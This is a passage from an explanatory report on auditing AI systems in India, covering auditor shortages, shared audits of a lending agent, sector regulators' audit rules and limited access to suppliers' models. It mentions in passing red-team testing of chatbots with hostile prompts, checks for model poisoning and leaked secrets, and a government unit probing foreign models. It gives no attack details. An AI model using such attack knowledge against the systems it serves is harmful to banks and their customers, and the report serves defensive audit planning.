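India has far more than 345 organisations that use AI, so the real demand could be many times higher. But most of them probably have fewer than ten systems in the top tiers, and an auditor who examines several similar chatbots at one bank won't need 20 days for each. The objection that India has too few skilled auditors is therefore plausible, but nobody can confirm it without counts of AI specialists and high-risk systems. CERT-In could count the specialists by asking empanelled firms to declare their AI auditors separately.

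If the shortage is real, a strict requirement for outside audits could make things worse. Firms with no AI specialists would accept the work, go through checklists, and issue certificates that look the same as those from careful auditors. The October 2026 Business Standard column *The new rules of cybersecurity* argues that regulation must go beyond compliance and put speed and preparedness first, but a certificate from an auditor who never attacked the chatbot would serve only compliance.

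Risk tiers are the best available answer to the shortage, because they let organisations reserve specialists for the systems that can do the most harm. If each of the 345 organisations needed a yearly outside audit for seven systems instead of ten, demand would fall to 2,415 audits a year, which one specialist per firm could handle. But an organisation that can't find an auditor may be tempted to move a high-risk system into a lower tier.

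### The cost of independence for a small firm

A shortage would also raise prices, which would hurt small firms most. Hindustan Times reported that the standards are uniform, so the startup with the loan agent can't save money by choosing a less independent auditor than a bank would need.

Auditing the agent separately for each of its forty lenders, at two million rupees per audit, would cost 80 million rupees. One full audit shared by all the lenders, plus a short check of each lender's own settings at 100,000 rupees, would cost six million, or 150,000 rupees per lender.

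A weakness of the shared audit is that the startup would choose and pay the auditor whose report forty lenders rely on. The lenders could instead appoint the auditor jointly and each pay a share. They also need enough detail to judge the report, but a full description of every unfixed flaw would help anyone who stole a copy from one of them. The auditor could give all the lenders the scope, the test methods and the number of findings at each level of severity, and tell each lender privately about flaws in its own settings.

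The short checks at each lender are still necessary because the agent may be safe in the startup's test environment but dangerous at a lender that lets it change applicants' records.

### Where regulators make empanelled auditors compulsory

According to Mondaq, the frameworks of the Reserve Bank of India and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) require the financial firms they regulate to use empanelled auditors for their general cyber security audits.

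SEBI applies its framework to stockbrokers partly through the exchanges. NSE gives its trading members rules for selecting auditors and a detailed list of items to audit. The auditor must mark each item as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and justify every "not applicable". This makes it harder to skip an awkward subject, but an auditor who only works through the list could miss a risk that isn't on it.

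These audits cover the servers, accounts and networks behind a broker's AI chatbot, since they are part of its information systems. It is less certain whether an auditor must also test the chatbot with hostile prompts. The best argument for requiring this is that NSE tells its members to follow the 2025 audit guidelines, which include CERT-In's other guidelines in the scope by default. A broker could reply that SEBI's framework sets the scope of this audit. Until SEBI or NSE settles the question, a broker can ask its empanelled auditor to audit the systems and test the chatbot in one visit, provided the firm has the skills.

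The Reserve Bank's December 2026 principles on model risk call for independent validation of outside providers' models, which is a somewhat different task from a security audit. An expert in credit models may be well qualified to validate a default-prediction model without working for an empanelled firm, while an empanelled auditor may know little about credit. A bank may therefore need both for its loan agent. The Reserve Bank of India's *Cybersecurity, Technology* directions (2026), dated 31 July, set binding rules on technology risk and assurance for the companies that supply borrowers' credit histories, beginning with the duties of their boards. These companies' security matters to the loan agent because a false credit history can lead it to approve a loan to a criminal.

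In the electricity sector, CERT-In's dedicated power team helps ensure that cyber security audits take place, according to PIB. The telecom regulator, TRAI, has gone further towards rules for AI itself. It published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October 2026, five days before CERT-In issued its own guidelines (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*). A telecom company would benefit from planning one set of evidence for both, though TRAI could still change its draft.

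### Auditing a model that belongs to someone else

An empanelled auditor with excellent AI skills may still be unable to examine the model itself. If a foreign company hosts the model behind the bank's assistant, what the auditor can check depends on what that company allows:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The same as any customer | Replies to hostile prompts, and everything on the bank's side | Where the training data came from; what changed between versions |
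| Release records and test reports | When the model changed and what the supplier tested | Whether the records are complete |
| The model and its training records | Data sources, signs of poisoning, and whether the model has memorised secrets | Which training examples led to a particular answer |

Critics can fairly argue that the bank shouldn't be responsible for evidence only the supplier has. CERT-In wants others to be able to verify training data independently, but the bank's auditor can't do that with ordinary customer access. CERT-In's June 2026 guidelines for technology providers help only a little, because they name no penalty for a supplier that refuses testing. A small bank also has little influence over a supplier with thousands of clients.

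The supplier also has legitimate reasons to refuse outside auditors access to its model. Any outsider with access might steal the model, and the supplier could not run its business with hundreds of audit teams on its premises. It could instead have one independent firm examine the model and share the report with all its customers. The bank's auditor would check who paid for that report, which model version it covers, and whether the tests resemble the bank's own use. The bank would learn little about whether the model leaks customers' balances from a test of how well it writes computer code.

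Government testing could supply some of what individual auditors can't get. In July 2026, CERT-In set up an "AI war room" to look for weaknesses in advanced foreign models (Raj 2026, *CERT-In AI War Room*). If CERT-In shared its results with empanelled auditors, they could concentrate on how each client uses the model. CERT-In would have to limit who sees the details, since criminals could also use a list of working attacks on a popular model.

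Lack of access is a weaker excuse for leaving the rest of the system unaudited. The bank decides which records the assistant can read, whether it can send email and who can switch it off, and its auditor can test all of this without the supplier's help. The worst flaw in the chatbot with one password to the whole customer database is in this part of the system.

The bank can also ask for audit rights when it chooses a supplier, since it has the most bargaining power before it signs. Narayanan and colleagues describe such rights as existing practice in supplier contracts in banking, telecoms and insurance. If every supplier refuses, the bank could run a freely downloadable model on its own servers. Its auditor could then test the model as often as necessary and use a hash value to confirm that nobody had changed it. But the bank would have to maintain the model itself and might still know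 very little about its training data.
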